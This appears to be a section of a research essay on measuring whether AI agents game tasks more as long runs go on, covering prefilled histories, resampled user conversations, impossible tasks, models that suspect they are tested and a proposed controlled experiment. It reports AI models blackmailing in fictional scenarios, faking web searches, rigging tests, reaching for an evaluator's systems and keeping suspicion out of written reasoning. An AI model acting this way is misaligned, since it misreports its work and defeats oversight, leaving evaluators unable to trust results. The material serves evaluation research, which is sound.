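
The main weakness of prefilled histories is that the model might never have produced them. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or similar thoughts at influential points in the model's reasoning. Sentences written by people, by other models or by the same model in another context had effects close to zero on average. The researchers then had the model generate many sentences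 at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

The borrowed and handwritten sentences did not change the model's immediate reasoning in about a quarter of the blackmail cases, compared with 11% for sentences it had generated on the spot. An artificial history could therefore make drift look weaker than it is. A separate model generated the sabotage histories in the institute's continuation tests, so the low rates of continued sabotage may be underestimates.

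A model's response to an earlier action also depends on who appears to have taken it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took false claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when they appeared as its own reasoning. A model might likewise question a shortcut taken by another agent but accept the same shortcut when the context presents it as the model's own.

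A tester can reduce these problems by letting the model produce the shortcut itself. The tester restarts the model from an early point where a shortcut is available until it takes the shortcut, then continues the run from there. If the model games 2% of the time at that point, each usable history takes about 50 attempts, which still use much less compute than 50 long runs.

### Resampling from stored runs

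Stored runs from real use provide more natural histories. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI resamples such records before it releases a model. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next response. Another model then grades the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to estimate how often each will occur after release. These estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates later measured in real use.

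Mismatches in the environment caused the biggest errors, while using another model's histories caused less error than one might expect. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's responses when continuing GPT-5.2's conversations with its responses when continuing its own. They estimate that the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold if the environment had been perfectly reproduced.

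The worst estimate was for calculator hacking, a form of gaming in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to how they reproduced the environment.

Agents are harder to resample than chatbots because their next action may depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tool results, and tested how realistic the simulation was on coding runs by OpenAI employees. They asked a judging model to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. At first, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%,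 almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

This may overstate how realistic the simulation is when a model games the task. The original run helps the simulator most when the new model makes similar tool calls. If the new model opens an answer file that the earlier agent never touched, the original run has no result to copy. The code or an earlier tool result may indicate what the file contains, but otherwise the simulator has to invent its contents.

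Even a saved copy of the whole environment may not continue as the original did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a benchmark in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. Once the researchers saved that too, the differences disappeared.

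This experiment did not use a language model and the final scores never changed, so the mismatch may not matter for gaming. Testers should still compare restored runs with an unedited original, because the restored copies can agree with each other but differ from the original. OpenAI also found that replays of its incidents did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, partly because it could not rebuild the environments perfectly.

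A tester could measure drift by restarting the same run from several points and offering the same new opportunity to game each time. If the model gamed more at the later points, editing the run's history could help identify the cause. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends resampling a step rather than deleting it, because deletion leaves the agent in an unnatural state.

Deleting a step can also leave its influence behind. A shortcut at step 50 might have almost no direct effect on step 1,000 but a large indirect one, because the agent built the rest of the project around it. Macar and colleagues found this kind of influence in a small reasoning model. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, then copied parts of its reasoning into prompts without the hint. The more reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer,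 even though the copied text never mentioned the hint. Similarly, a history with one shortcut edited out could still push a model towards gaming.

Resampling also covers only situations that a stored run has reached. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

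### Tasks built to fail quickly

A tester can also create the late state by making the agent fail early. The tester gives the agent a task with contradictory tests or a broken tool, returns several failures and sees whether it rigs the result, keeps trying or reports the problem. With contradictory tests, as in ImpossibleBench, the tester needs no separate judge to detect gaming.

Short tests can show how a model responds to failure within a few dozen steps. They may miss effects that take longer to build, such as the slow rise of the "desperate" vector in Claude Mythos Preview. They also cannot reproduce habits that form over a long stretch of mostly successful work.

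AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test and accidentally made the task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A standard coding test would have given the model no chance to go this far, because the most serious way to cheat on one is often to edit a test file.

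Impossible tasks are also unusually easy to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues had fresh copies of GPT-5.2 read about 1,000 of the model's runs on gaming tests, including impossible coding tasks, and say whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified every run as a test. The model had reasoned about how someone might grade or oversee its work in 76% of these runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

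Researchers can run a gentler version of the same test on ordinary tasks. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes experiments that randomly assign what happens at certain points during a run. For example, after a failed coding submission, the agent has an even chance of receiving adversarial or neutral feedback. The draw repeats at every eligible point, so researchers can compare the effect of the feedback early and late without replaying any runs. The same design could show whether adversarial feedback leads to gaming when an honest solution is still available. It could not directly randomise whether the model takes its first shortcut, because the model chooses that itself.

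### When the model suspects a test

All of these methods could give distorted results if the model suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the institute's earlier investigation, Mythos 5 raised the possibility in 2% of runs, although the two figures may come from different kinds of test.

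If a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of runs, a tester has very little information about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. In 300 runs, about 12 would be free of suspicion. If the model gamed in none of them, the tester could say with 95% confidence only that its gaming rate without suspicion was below 22%. Those 12 runs might also be unusual in some way that made them seem real.

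The absence of written suspicion is also becoming harder to interpret. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its work. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model could therefore suspect that it is being tested without writing down that suspicion.

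Models are less likely to recognise a test built from stored conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of resampled ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of ordinary evaluations. But the resampled conversations came from ChatGPT and each contained only one new response, so a long agent run with simulated tools could be easier to recognise.

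A model that suspects it is being tested can look either better or worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

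This may help explain why Fable 5.2 gamed much less after peralice added one sentence to the prompt, since that sentence revealed that it was a test and roughly what it measured. Fable 5.2 had a low rate of gaming in most of the environments designed as traps, but it gamed a task from a public benchmark whose flaws were accidental. Although this was a single tentative check, it suggests that traps can understate gaming in the newest models.

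The greatest danger in a test for drift is that the model's suspicion of being tested changes with the length of the history. Suppose a model games 5% of the time when it suspects a test and 25% of the time when it does not. It suspects a test in 90% of short runs but in only 30% of long ones, because a long record of ordinary work looks more realistic. Its gaming rate would be 7% in the short runs and 19% in the long ones. In real use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 25% in both short and long runs. The tests would show drift that hardly occurs in practice and understate how much the model games.

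### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would present the same final choice after histories that differ in controlled ways. The choice might be a failing test that the agent could either fix honestly or rig, with the weakness pointed out in neutral terms. The histories would vary in three respects:

- length, such as 50 or 1,000 steps
- failures, such as 2 or 40
- earlier shortcuts, either none or one that succeeded

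In ordinary runs, an agent that has worked for longer has usually failed more often and had more chances to game. Testing all eight combinations of these three factors would separate their effects. The tester would then repeat the experiment with two copies of the model from the same checkpoint. One would receive the training against gaming, and the other would receive an equal amount of unrelated training.

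The tester should add length using ordinary, successful work from stored runs. The added failures could be server outages, and a separate version with failed tests would show the effect of evidence that the task is difficult. The earlier shortcuts should be the model's own, but another version could attribute the same shortcuts to a previous agent to test whether it matters who took them.

The project's files also have to match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the researchers reset the project to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when the agents inherited the results of earlier work. If an earlier shortcut damaged the project, a later increase in gaming might come from the damage rather than from the memory of the shortcut. Repairing only the files would make the project contradict the agent's record of it. The tester could avoid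 both problems by placing the earlier shortcut in a finished part of the project that does not affect the final choice.

Eight histories and two copies of the model make 16 groups. With 30 trials in each, the tester would need 480 final choices. Each copy would face 120 choices after short histories and 120 after long ones. Its choices would also split evenly between histories with few and many failures, and between those with and without an earlier shortcut. Comparing 120 choices with 120 others would detect a rise from 40% to 58% about four times out of five. Every trial should start from a different stored run, because 30 restarts of the same run would mostly reflect that run's peculiarities. Measuring how the factors combine, such as whether failures matter more after an earlier shortcut, would take more trials.

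Suppose, as an invented example, that the experiment gave these rates of gaming:

| | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| Without the training | 40% | 58% |
| With the training | 2% | 20% |
| Reduction in percentage points | 38 | 38 |
| Share of gaming prevented | 95% | about 66% |

Gaming rises by 18 points in both copies, so the training prevents 38 shortcuts per 100 choices after both short and long histories. However, it prevents a smaller share of gaming after long histories. If it still prevented 95%, the trained copy's rate would be 2.9% instead of 20%. A developer who had measured only the short histories would expect an 18% chance of at least one shortcut in ten such choices, but late in a run the chance would be 89%.

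Another way to read the table is to treat the long history as a separate cause of gaming. In the untrained copy, 40% of choices are shortcuts without the long history, and the history turns 30% of the other 60% into shortcuts, which brings the total to 58%. By the same calculation, the history turns about 18% of the trained copy's otherwise honest choices into shortcuts. On this reading, the training prevents 95% of the gaming that occurs without the long history but only about 39% of the gaming that the history adds. The developer would then have good reason to include more long histories in training.

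If the trained copy's rate instead rose from 2% to 2.9%, that would mean that long runs are more tempting but the training is as effective as before. A rise to 58% would mean that the long history had completely cancelled the training's effect. Without the untrained copy, a tester could not tell how much of any rise was due to the training losing its effect.

The tester would also need to check whether agents in every group suspected they were being tested. The tester should ask after the agent's final choice, because asking earlier might influence it. Fresh copies of the agent could separately judge how realistic each record looks. If the long histories seemed more realistic than the short ones, the tester would have to make the short ones more convincing and repeat the comparison.

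With this experiment, a tester would need fewer long runs, but would still need some. A history of 1,000 natural steps has to come from an agent that took those steps, and a developer who expects agents to work for a week would need histories from week-long runs.
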